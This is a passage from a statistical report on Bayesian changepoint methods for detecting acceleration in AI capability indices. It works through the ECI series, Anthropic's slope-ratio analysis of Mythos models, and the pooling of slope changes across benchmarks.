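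The probability of a change at any time has the opposite weakness, because it tends to rise as the series gets longer. With a hazard of 0.1, the prior probability of at least one change in a series of 20 values is 86% (own calculation). This measure also counts slowdowns, as well as speed-ups that have since ended. For monitoring AI, the most useful quantity is probably the chance that growth sped up within a stated period, such as the last two years. The run lengths give the chance of a change in that period, and the estimates for the segments before and after the change give its direction.

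The run length gives only the time since the latest change. To recover earlier changes, Fearnhead and Liu draw break dates from stored probabilities, as in Fearnhead's offline method, but start with the latest change and work backwards. The draws also give the chance that growth sped up and later slowed again.

### Irregular release dates

With irregular release dates, each gap between models needs its own hazard:

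hᵢ = 1 − exp(−Δᵢ / L)

Here Δᵢ is the length of the gap in years. With one break every 20 years on average (L = 20), the hazard is 4.9% for the 364 days between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 0.1% for the week between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (own calculation).

Updating only when a model sets a record creates another problem, because a slowdown produces fewer records. During the 50-week pause after GPT-4, an analyst following only the ECI frontier would have had nothing to update on, even though the lack of a record is also evidence. The analyst can use that evidence by counting major releases that fell short of the frontier, or by including in the likelihood the probability that no release in the gap would beat the record.

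### From growth rates to lines

The worked example assumes that the analyst observes growth rates directly. In practice, the analyst calculates each rate from two scores:

growth rate = (new score − previous score) / years between them

Growth rates are nearly useless when calculated from models released close together. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 on the ECI and o3 scored 146.8 a week later, which is a growth rate of 146 points a year. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of that rate is about 220 points a year. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released a year apart, it is about 4 points a year (own calculation). The predictive density therefore has to allow for a different amount of noise in each growth rate.

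Successive growth rates also share a score, so their errors are correlated. A lucky score for one model raises the growth rate leading up to it and lowers the growth rate after it. When all the scores are equally precise, the correlation between the errors of successive rates is −0.5, regardless of the time between releases.

Ignoring this correlation can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose all the noise in the worked example's six growth rates comes from errors in seven annual scores. Treating the rates as independent gives a Bayes factor of about 100 for a single change before the fifth rate. Including the correlation raises it to about 85,000 (own calculation), because one lucky score can produce one high growth rate but not two in a row, which makes the second high rate much stronger evidence. The independent calculation is right only if the noise is real variation in growth from year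 to year. Data on actual AI models probably contain both kinds of noise, and the analyst should model them separately.

Applying the method to the scores themselves is usually better. For each run length, the analyst fits a line to the scores since the last change and uses it to predict the new model's score at its release date. Wendelberger and colleagues use such regressions on satellite measurements of forests, which have gaps because of cloud and vary with the seasons.

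A new line needs a prior for its starting level as well as its slope, and a fixed prior does not work for a rising series. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (Yoshizawa, 2022) shows this with a simulated series whose average rises from 0 to 80 in steps of 10. With a prior centred on 0, the standard method detects the early steps easily but gradually loses sensitivity as the series moves away from 0. Yoshizawa therefore restarts the calculation from the new level whenever the method detects a change. This is convenient, but it treats a probable change as certain, which is a serious drawback when the evidence is as weak as it is for AI. Yoshizawa also considers using rates of change instead of the original values, but warns that this can lose information.

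At a hinge, the new line has to start where the old one ends, so the old line supplies the missing prior. In *Efficient Bayesian Analysis of Multiple Changepoint Models with Dependence across Segments*, Fearnhead and Liu (2009) extend their method to lines and curves that may either join or jump at a change. They give joining and jumping equal prior probability and allow uneven spacing between observations. An analyst could therefore use the method to compare a hinge with a jump followed by a new slope as each AI model comes out.

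This extension is only approximate. The starting level of a new line depends on the previous line, which depends on the date of the change before that, and so on. The number of possible histories therefore grows exponentially. Fearnhead and Liu replace the resulting mixture of distributions with a single distribution that has the same mean and variance. In their simulations, the error was negligible.

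With only 17 points, the analyst can skip this shortcut, add the new score and repeat the calculation over every possible hinge date. This gives the same answer as an exact online update with the same priors. Data series on frontier AI models are too short for the online method's speed to matter, unlike the 4,050 borehole readings that Adams and MacKay analysed.

### The ECI series in order of release

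No published analysis of AI capabilities appears to use the run-length method, not even Anthropic's release-by-release tracking of its own index. The table below shows how the evidence for the ECI's best-fitting break, a hinge on 8 April 2024, would have built up. It recalculates the Bayes factor using only the models released up to each date. The slope change has a normal prior with s = 7, and the last column starts from a 20% probability of a break on 8 April 2024 (own calculation, with the variance of the scores fixed at 9.9).

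| Newest model | Release date | Bayes factor | Probability of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 1.0 | 20% |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0.9 | 18% |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 1.3 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2025 | 1.4 | 26% |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 2.5 | 39% |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 4.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 6.7 | 63% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 6.3 | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 | 73% |

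The probability takes 14 months to pass 50%, mostly because a series with a hinge near its end is hard to distinguish from a straight line. When o1 was released, the best estimate of the slope change was already 11 points a year, higher than the final 7.1, but the evidence for any change was still negligible.

Detection would have been slower in real time. The calculation assumes that the analyst suspected the right date from the start. Someone averaging over all possible dates would have had weaker evidence at the end, with a Bayes factor of 3.4 instead of 11. The calculation also uses scores and scatter from a later version of the index, which nobody had in 2024. The simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had a much shorter delay of about three months, which is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an analyst could have confirmed this break.

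An analyst who ran a significance test after each of these nine releases would also have to correct for testing nine times. Wendelberger and colleagues raise this problem with repeated retrospective tests. The Bayesian probability needs no such correction if the analyst sets the priors in advance and doesn't change them.

### Outliers

The standard method easily misclassifies an isolated odd value as a change. In the worked example, suppose the sixth growth rate had been 1.8 instead of 3.1, so that growth seemed to return to normal after one exceptional year. With a hazard of 0.1, the probability of no change would rise from 25% to only 54%, compared with 85% before the odd value (own calculation). Normally distributed noise makes a value as far out as 3.4 so improbable that a change remains almost as likely an explanation.

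*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) gives a real example. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by 150 points within seconds, then recovered. The standard method finds three changepoints in that day's prices, while the paper's robust version finds none.

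In ordinary Bayesian updating, a single extreme value can shift the estimates without limit. The robust version by Altamirano and colleagues limits the influence of any one value by giving less weight to extreme ones. In ten simulated series with 2% outliers, 91% of the changes that the robust method reported were real, compared with 60% for the standard method. The robust method was only slightly slower, taking 1.6 observations on average to detect a change instead of 1.1. Altamirano and colleagues leave the extension to regression models for future work, so the method does not yet apply to a change of slope.

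Wendelberger and colleagues' method handles slopes and adds an outlier state, with its own wide distribution, that any observation may come from. When the method detects a possible change, it also calculates the probability that one of the recent observations was an outlier. If that probability is high enough, the analyst removes the observation and continues with the old trend.

A version of this idea has a modest effect on the worked example. Suppose the fifth and sixth values each have a 5% chance of being outliers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. The probabilities of no change, with a hazard of 0.1, are then (own calculation):

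| Data so far | Standard method | With an outlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth value is 3.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sixth value is 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sixth value is 1.8 instead | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The outlier state makes the analyst slower to react to the first high value but barely weakens the conclusion once a second high value confirms the first. This seems a good tradeoff for capability data, since acting on a false acceleration could be harmful and the next frontier model usually arrives within months.

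Some robust methods are too slow to detect changes in short series. In Wendelberger and colleagues' simulations, an earlier robust method needed between 20 and 34 observations to detect a change, while the standard method needed three or four in most cases. On their deforestation data, the earlier robust method detected 2% of the changes, compared with 87% for the method with an outlier state, probably because many of the series ended too soon. The ECI frontier has 17 points, so a method with a 20-observation delay could not have found a break in it.

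### Learning the hazard from the data

Since the answer depends so much on the hazard, it would be convenient to estimate the hazard from the same series. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) introduces a hierarchical version of the method that does this. The analyst puts a prior on the hazard and updates it along with the run length. If the series seems to change often, higher hazards become more probable, so the method detects the next change sooner.

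This works when a series contains many changes. The worked example has at most one obvious change, and its six values are only 4.6 times as probable with a hazard of 0.1 as with a hazard of 0.01. An analyst who initially considered the two hazards equally likely would end with a 13% probability of no change, compared with 6% using only the 0.1 hazard and 47% using only the 0.01 hazard (own calculation).

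The ECI series contains even less information about the hazard. With s = 7, its scores are only about 2.3 times as probable if breaks come every 4 years as if they come every 80 (own calculation, allowing for at most one hinge). Even if the analyst knew that exactly one break had occurred in the four years, a 95% interval for the average time between breaks would run from about 9 months to about 160 years (own calculation).

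An analyst who learns the hazard must therefore still choose another prior. Giving equal weight to average gaps of 4, 20 and 80 years between breaks produces a 58% probability of a break in the ECI series. Putting 80% of the weight on the 80-year gap and 10% on each of the others lowers it to 32% (own calculation).

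## Judging one model that scores above the trend

In April 2026 Anthropic had to interpret a single unusually high score. Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, scored 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, which put it about five months ahead of the trend (own calculation). Anthropic has since published scores for several more models, so an analyst can compare the first interpretations with the later scores.

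The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with many internal benchmarks added. Anthropic's analysis is not Bayesian and gives no probability that growth sped up, but its published figures are enough for a rough Bayesian calculation.

### The slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, introduced a measure called the slope ratio. Anthropic uses only its own models, keeps the best-scoring configuration of each, and drops any model that did not set a new high. It then chooses a break date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means progress became twice as fast.

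Anthropic did this three times, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Depending on the break, growth after it was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as growth before it.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this range. Suppose the newest model lies E points above an old line with slope b, and the new line starts T years before that model. Then:

slope ratio = 1 + E / (b × T)

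A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's estimate, based on eight models, that the old slope was about 13.6 points a year. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the extra 5.8 points are spread over 0.37 years, which adds about 16 points a year and makes the new slope 2.2 times the old one. If the break is at Opus 4.6, they are spread over 0.17 years, which adds about 35 points a year and raises the ratio to 3.6 (own calculation). Anthropic's maximum ratio of 4.3 would follow if Opus 4.6 had scored nearly 2 points below the old line, because the new line would then start lower.

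The ratio can therefore become very large just because two models came out close together. With the break at Opus 4.6, a model released ten weeks later needed to score only 2.3 points above the old line to give a ratio of 2. An excess of 1 point would have given a ratio of 1.4 (own calculation).

A model's distance above the trend also depends on which date is used. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date would put its score 7.4 points above the old line instead of 5.8 (own calculation), although a fair comparison would also need the internal dates of the earlier models.

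### Four explanations for one high score

The first explanation is noise. The benchmarks may happen to suit Mythos Preview, or the model may be unusually good even though the trend hasn't changed. In either case, later models should fall back to the old trend.

Later models should stay about 6 points above the old line if the level jumped, but rise further above it with every release if the slope changed.

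Mythos Preview may also belong to a different class of model, for example a larger one. Mythos models would then follow a new trend line, parallel to and above the old one, while Opus models stayed on the old line. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this view in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributing the high score to the model's extra size.

The table shows how far above the old line each explanation would put four later models. The range for the new slope covers a break at either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 (own calculation, with mid-July as the date for Opus 5).

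| Explanation | Opus 4.7 (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level jump | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| New slope | 6–7 | 9–12 | 10–15 | 12–20 |
| Different class | 0 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

The practical difference is large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* projects what would happen if time horizons doubled every month from Mythos Preview onwards, while noting that the model might just be an outlier. That projection makes sense only if the slope has changed.

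### What one score could show in April

A Bayesian analyst needs to know how unlikely a score 5.8 points above the old trend would be if that trend still held. This depends mostly on the measurement error, which the published intervals probably understate.

Anthropic calculates its 95% intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For Mythos Preview, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. But any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so they vary less than scores from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. If the score behaved like a simple average of independent benchmark results, the refits would vary half as much, and the standard deviation across new sets would be about 3.4 points (own calculation).

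Suppose the size of a jump has a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The Bayes factor for a jump over noise is then about 60 with the published error and about 1.5 with the doubled error. An analyst who gave a jump at this release a 10% prior probability would raise it to 87% in the first case and 15% in the second (own calculation).

The evidence barely distinguished a jump from a new slope. Assuming the break was at Opus 4.6 and the slope change had a prior standard deviation of 14 points a year, the score was at most about twice as probable under a jump as under a new slope (own calculation). A jump and a different class of model make the same prediction for Mythos Preview, so only the analyst's prior could separate them.

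In the first of two checks of its own, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and described the slope ratio as relatively stable. But in its conclusion in the same card, it acknowledged that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

The second was a walk-forward test, in which Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. This is a good way to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. However, the card gives no figures from the test, so an outsider cannot tell how unusual Mythos Preview was.

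Neither check can make up for a shortage of hard tests. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the result.

### What the next releases showed

Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic openly called Opus 4.7 the weaker model. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, which Anthropic considered within normal error. Because it did not advance the frontier, it did not enter the slope ratio.

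The table gives the later scores. Anthropic calculated the first two distances from the old line. The others are this report's own calculations, which assume that the Mythos models already on the index kept their distance of 5.8 points each time Anthropic refitted the index.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | 5.8 |
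| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | not given | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | not given | 1 to 2 |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 5.8 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | about 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | about 5 |

The scores come from different versions of the index. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for previous launches. It also rescored Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the same 11, and Opus 4.8 scored between them.

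Mythos 5 was the first real test, because it advanced the frontier. The AECI section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model puts it above the historical trend by about as much as Mythos Preview was, but the summary and conclusion describe it as on the trend. These statements agree only if "the trend" means the old line in the AECI section and the same line shifted upwards in the summary and conclusion. Mythos 5 was clearly above the old line.

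Anthropic argued that this result did not fit compounding acceleration, in which each model helps to build the next one faster, because the gap would then have grown. The score rose by 2.4 points in the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, or 13.8 points a year (own calculation), which is almost exactly the old slope. The match is this close partly by luck, since the uncertainty in each score is about as large as the rise.

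Opus 5 complicated the idea of two classes. Anthropic reported that it was the first Opus model to score above the trend, after two that had stayed on it. Someone who attributes the high Mythos scores to size would have to explain why an Opus model scored as well. The improvement may have begun in the Mythos models and reached the Opus models a few months later.

Anthropic also treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier point, although its score was nominally the highest so far. The decision was reasonable because Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by only 0.8 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. But it departed from the stated rule of including models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 later called Opus 5 the "previous frontier". An analyst should decide in advance how to treat such near-ties.

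Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, the highest score on Anthropic's refitted index. The refit had lowered Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.5 and Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.7, so comparing the new score with Opus 5's old one wrongly suggests a slight fall. Growth from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was about 11 points a year (own calculation), slightly below the old slope.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a "one-time event" that raised the whole line without permanently speeding up progress. The falling slope ratio supports this. With the old line held fixed and the break at Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.6 after Mythos Preview, 2.5 after Mythos 5 and 1.9 after Mythos 5.1 (own calculation). The ratio would stay roughly constant if the slope had really changed, but after a level jump it falls towards 1 because the same gain is spread over more time.

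The three Mythos scores also make noise a poorer explanation. With the same priors as before, the Bayes factor for a jump over noise is now in the thousands with the published errors and about 5 with the doubled ones (own calculation). Both figures assume that the errors are independent. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks suit Mythos models, all three scores are too high for the same reason, and repeating the measurement does not correct the bias.

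The case for a jump over a new slope is weaker. The Bayes factor is about 12 with the published errors and less than 2 when those errors are doubled. The case also depends on leaving out the Opus models. If the analyst expects every release to follow the same trend, the low scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 make the rise look gradual, and the two explanations fit about equally well (own calculation). Leaving them out seems right for measuring how fast Anthropic's best models improve, but doing so affects the result as much as the choice of prior does.

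There may also have been a jump followed by a faster slope. Growth across the three Mythos models is about 12 points a year, with a standard error of about 8 from the published intervals (own calculation). A doubled slope of 27 points a year is just within two standard errors. The scores up to September fit a jump with no lasting acceleration better, but five months is too short to rule out lasting acceleration.

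### Whether the slope changed, and why

Anthropic's safety threshold requires an acceleration that AI caused, so Anthropic uses the slope measurement only as a first screen. It investigates the cause if it finds an acceleration, and otherwise considers an AI-driven one unlikely.

The first half of that rule is less reliable than it seems. Progress may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so a steady slope could require more and more help from AI. Anthropic reported in September that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. AI can therefore be contributing a lot even when the trend line is straight, if progress would otherwise have slowed. A straight line is still good evidence that overall progress has not doubled in speed, which is what the threshold concerns.

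For Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that its capability trajectory had bent upwards but gave four reasons for denying that AI had doubled the pace.

The most direct reason was that the gains came from human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said the earlier models they had didn't help significantly. Their account would settle the question if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic kept the details secret for competitive reasons and shared more only with external reviewers.

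Another reason was that any AI contribution to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, since its own usefulness could show up only in later ones. This is true, but it means the question has to be asked again of those later models. Mythos 5 came out three and a half months after staff began using Mythos Preview, and much of the work on it may have been done before then. Mythos 5.1 is a better test, though it is only one model.

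Anthropic also argued that faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But experiments also need computing power, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. If the relationship is a simple power law, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. The exponent in that law is about 0.19; with an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace (own calculation). Anthropic did not publish the estimate behind its figure, so this step most needs outside scrutiny. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains, which would make the speedup smaller.

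Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked mainly the positive claims, so its follow-up could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

Together these reasons make an AI-caused doubling before April unlikely, mainly because later scores did not keep moving further above the old trend line. They are weaker evidence against one in the months since. In September Anthropic described early signs of potential acceleration and warned that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure a very recent change. Many of those indicators are secret. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic uses the AECI to judge both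 whether the previous model sped up progress and whether the new one will. The index measures past progress, so it is much better suited to the first question.

A general index can also miss faster progress in the skills that matter most for AI research. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than two other recent Claude models in a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. This was consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, but the model was still below expert level on tasks that needed more judgement.

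METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October. That is hard to reconcile with a one-time jump, which would shift the trend line upwards without making it steeper, although the low end of METR's range would mean hardly any change in pace. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, but that score is on Epoch AI's scale and cannot be compared with the AECI line, so it does not settle the question. Testing for a one-time jump would require AECI scores for Fable 5.2 and the earlier Mythos models from the same refit.

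## Pooling trends across benchmarks

Faster progress in just one subject, such as mathematics, could raise the slope of the ECI. Fitting several benchmarks together can show how widespread a speed-up was, and it adds to the limited data available. But benchmarks that test the same AI models partly repeat the same evidence, so treating them as independent can make a weak case look nearly certain.

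### The hierarchical slope-change model

The first step gives every benchmark its own hinge:

scoreᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ × tᵢ + δⱼ × max(0, tᵢ − c) + noise

Here i is the AI model, j is the benchmark, c is the date of the break and aⱼ is the benchmark's starting level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were about 50 times shorter. Because each benchmark has its own aⱼ, differences in level like this one do not affect the comparison of growth rates.

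The second step puts the slope changes into common units, since an analyst can't average ECI points with doublings of a time horizon:

θⱼ = log₂((bⱼ + δⱼ) / bⱼ)

A θ of 0 means that growth did not change, 1 means that it doubled and −1 means that it halved.

The third step assumes that the speed-ups come from a shared normal distribution, whose mean μ is the typical speed-up and whose standard deviation ω is the spread between benchmarks. If μ is 1 and ω is 0.5, about two-thirds of benchmarks sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. The analyst then needs priors for μ and ω. A normal prior for μ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 matches the one suggested earlier for the ratio of two growth rates.

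A quick version fits each benchmark separately, keeps the estimate of θⱼ and its standard error, and combines them across benchmarks. This is unreliable if the early slope is close to zero, because the ratio can then take almost any value. Fitting all the benchmarks together is safer when the series are short.

No published study appears to have fitted this full model to AI benchmarks, though several have used parts of it.

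### Separate fits, complete pooling and partial pooling

Suppose four benchmarks give log₂ speed-ups of 0.9, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.0, each with a standard error of 0.4. Growth appears to have roughly doubled on the first three and not changed on the fourth.

Separate fits leave these estimates alone. Complete pooling assumes that all four benchmarks had the same speed-up, which amounts to setting ω to zero. Partial pooling takes a weighted average for each benchmark:

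pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × μ

where w = ω² / (ω² + standard error²)

With a flat prior on μ, the results are (own calculation):

| Benchmark | Separate fit | Partial pooling, ω = 0.5 | Partial pooling, ω = 0.1 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Third | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

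The choice of method barely affects the results for the first three benchmarks, but it almost entirely determines the result for the fourth. The probability that growth sped up on the fourth benchmark is 50% from its own data, 79% with the spread ω set to 0.5, and 99.9% with ω set to 0.1 (own calculation). An analyst who chose the smaller spread would report a near-certain acceleration even though the benchmark's own data showed none.

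The probability that μ is above zero also depends on the spread, though less strongly. It falls from 0.9997 when ω is 0.1 to 0.986 when ω is 0.5.

*EconEvals* (2025) provides real estimates to pool, although they are slopes rather than slope changes. It tested eight models on three economic tasks. At the basic difficulty level, scores rose by 34 points a year in procurement, 27 in scheduling and 17 in pricing, with standard errors of 8, 12 and 2. Complete pooling gives 18 points a year with a standard error of 2, because pricing gets 91% of the weight. Partial pooling, with ω estimated at 8.5 points from the same three slopes, gives 24 with a standard error of 6 (own calculation, treating the errors as independent). The partial-pooling estimate is better for judging how fast models improve at tasks like these, because a precise measurement of pricing can't replace one of procurement.

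### Why the spread is hard to estimate

The invented estimates are not enough to determine the spread, ω. They are only 1.12 times as probable with ω = 0.1 as with ω = 0.5. The best-fitting value is 0.27, but the estimates are almost as probable with no spread (own calculation).

More precise scores would help only up to a point, because the main problem is having too few benchmarks. Even if the analyst knew all four speed-ups exactly, a 95% interval for ω would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times their standard deviation. With 31 benchmarks, it would run from 0.80 to 1.34 times the standard deviation (own calculation).

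*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows the same difficulty in real data. It fits a Bayesian hierarchical model to nine benchmarks for AI agents and estimates the spread of their average results at 2.45, with an interval from 1.39 to 4.21. Average results are much easier to measure than changes of slope, so nine benchmarks would probably give an even less precise estimate of ω.

The prior on ω therefore matters. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why the inverse-gamma prior, a former default in statistical software, is a bad choice. As ω approaches zero, the likelihood levels off at a positive value, so the data can never rule out zero spread. The inverse-gamma prior has a sharp peak close to zero that the data can't remove, so the fitted groups end up looking more alike than they should. For benchmarks, this would cause almost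 complete pooling, even though the analyst never chose it.

Gelman's example is a set of coaching programmes for a school test. A uniform prior on the spread worked well with eight schools, but with only three it left a long tail of implausibly large spreads, which would make the model pool too little. Gelman recommended the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. For fewer, he suggested a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls away slowly, with a scale that is high but not absurd. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for the half-Cauchy as the default. In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), Gelman favours a half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which has a much thinner tail.

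On the log₂ scale, a spread of 1 means that speed-ups typically differ from the average by a factor of two. That is high but believable, so a scale of 1 suits both priors here. The table shows the probability that μ is above zero after averaging over ω. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the errors of different benchmarks, for reasons explained below (own calculation, with a flat prior on μ).

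| Prior on ω | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, SD 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| Half-normal, SD 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Uniform | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The uniform prior is too weak here. With independent errors, its 95% interval for ω extends to 3.3, a value at which speed-ups would typically differ from the average by a factor of ten. The half-normal prior of scale 1 lowers the upper end to about 1.4.

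Other data could help in choosing the scale. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard to estimate how fast scores rise with model size, letting that slope vary by benchmark, architecture, contributor and tuning method. The reliability of the average slope was 0.53, which implies that the standard deviation of the slopes was about 94% of their average (own calculation). These slopes are on size rather than time, and they don't directly measure changes of slope. But they make a spread as small as 0.1 hard to defend without a specific reason.

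### When the same models take every test

Errors on different benchmarks are not independent, because mostly the same AI models are tested on each one. If a developer releases one unusually good model just after the break, it raises the later slope on every benchmark at once, and the analyst sees several accelerations that all come from that model.

With J benchmarks and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the average has an error variance of:

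standard error² × (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) / J

With ρ at 0.7, four benchmarks measure the typical speed-up only as precisely as 1.3 independent ones would. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones (own calculation, leaving out the real spread ω).

A correlation of 0.7 between benchmarks is plausible. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the standard deviation between models is 0.78 for ability shared across all nine benchmarks and 0.52 for strengths or weaknesses specific to one benchmark. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.69 between a model's results on two benchmarks (own calculation, ignoring differences in agent software). Some of that correlation arises because newer models are better at everything. The trend lines would remove this effect, so the correlation between departures from the trend could be lower.

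The next table shows results for the four invented benchmarks, including when "no typical change" (μ = 0) has its own probability, as in the earlier comparisons of a hinge with a straight line. The Bayes factors use the normal prior on μ with standard deviation 1. The last column uses the 18% prior probability corresponding to one break every 20 years (own calculation).

| Errors | ω | Probability that μ > 0, flat prior | Bayes factor for a typical change | Probability of a typical change |
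|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.9997 | 51 | 92% |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.986 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Correlation 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 1.9 | 29% |
| Correlation 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 21% |

Judging by the Bayes factors, only the first of the four cases is convincing, and it depends on two assumptions that are probably both false. The other three look convincing only in the third column. The last row gives almost no evidence of a change, but the probability that μ is positive, which assumes that a change occurred, is still 95%.

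Correlated errors also reduce the pooling. If the four benchmarks share most of their errors, the shared errors can't explain why the fourth result differs from the others, so the difference is more likely to be real. The fourth estimate then moves only to 0.58 with ω at 0.1, or to 0.11 with ω at 0.5, compared with 0.66 and 0.27 for independent errors. The data also become informative about the spread, with ω = 0.5 being 11 times as probable as ω = 0.1 (own calculation). The smaller spread in the third row therefore fits these estimates poorly.

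If the individual scores are available, the analyst does not have to guess the correlation. All the benchmarks that an AI model took can share one term, uᵢ, for the model's real departure from the trend, and the fit then estimates how large these departures are. Related models need a similar shared term for their family. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are adapted or merged versions of a few base models, so treating them as independent overstates the precision.

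### Shared, clustered and separate break dates

The model so far uses one break date c for every benchmark, but a new training method might affect mathematics immediately and other skills a year later, or never.

Assuming that benchmarks share a break date gives more power to detect a break when the assumption is right. In the earlier example, the scores were 2, 4 and 12 times as probable with a break at the first, second and third dates as with no break. If a second benchmark gives the same numbers and each benchmark has its own date, the analyst averages within each benchmark and multiplies the averages, so the combined scores are 6 × 6 = 36 times as probable with breaks as without. With a shared date, the analyst multiplies first and then averages, which gives (4 + 16 + 144) / 3, or about 55. If the second benchmark's numbers came in the opposite order, the shared date would give only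 about 21 (own calculation, with independent errors). The evidence for a common cause is therefore stronger when the benchmarks agree on the date and weaker when they disagree.

Bardwell, Eckley and colleagues (2016), in *Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data*, explain that analysing every series separately loses power because it ignores that changes often happen together, while analysing the sum of the series can hide a change that affects only a few of them. Their method calculates, for each series, how well every possible date fits as its most recent break. It then sorts the series into a small number of groups, each with one date, and can leave one group with no break. They applied it to 160 weekly series of events in a telecommunications network, using a version that fits a separate line to each segment and limits the influence of outliers. On AI data, the method might put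 mathematics and programming in one group and the benchmarks without a speed-up in another.

Fan and Mackey (2015), in *Empirical Bayesian analysis of simultaneous changepoints in multiple data sequences*, build the clustering of breaks into the prior. Each date gets its own break probability, and each series breaks at that date with that probability. The probability is near zero for most dates but high for a few.

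Evidence of a break in one benchmark can raise the estimated probability of a break in another. Suppose that in 1% of months an event gives every benchmark a 70% chance of a break, and that in other months the chance is 0.1%. Before any scores come in, a given benchmark has a 0.8% chance of breaking in a given month. If the analyst learns that another benchmark certainly broke that month, the chance rises to 61% (own calculation). The benchmark's own scores can still outweigh this evidence.

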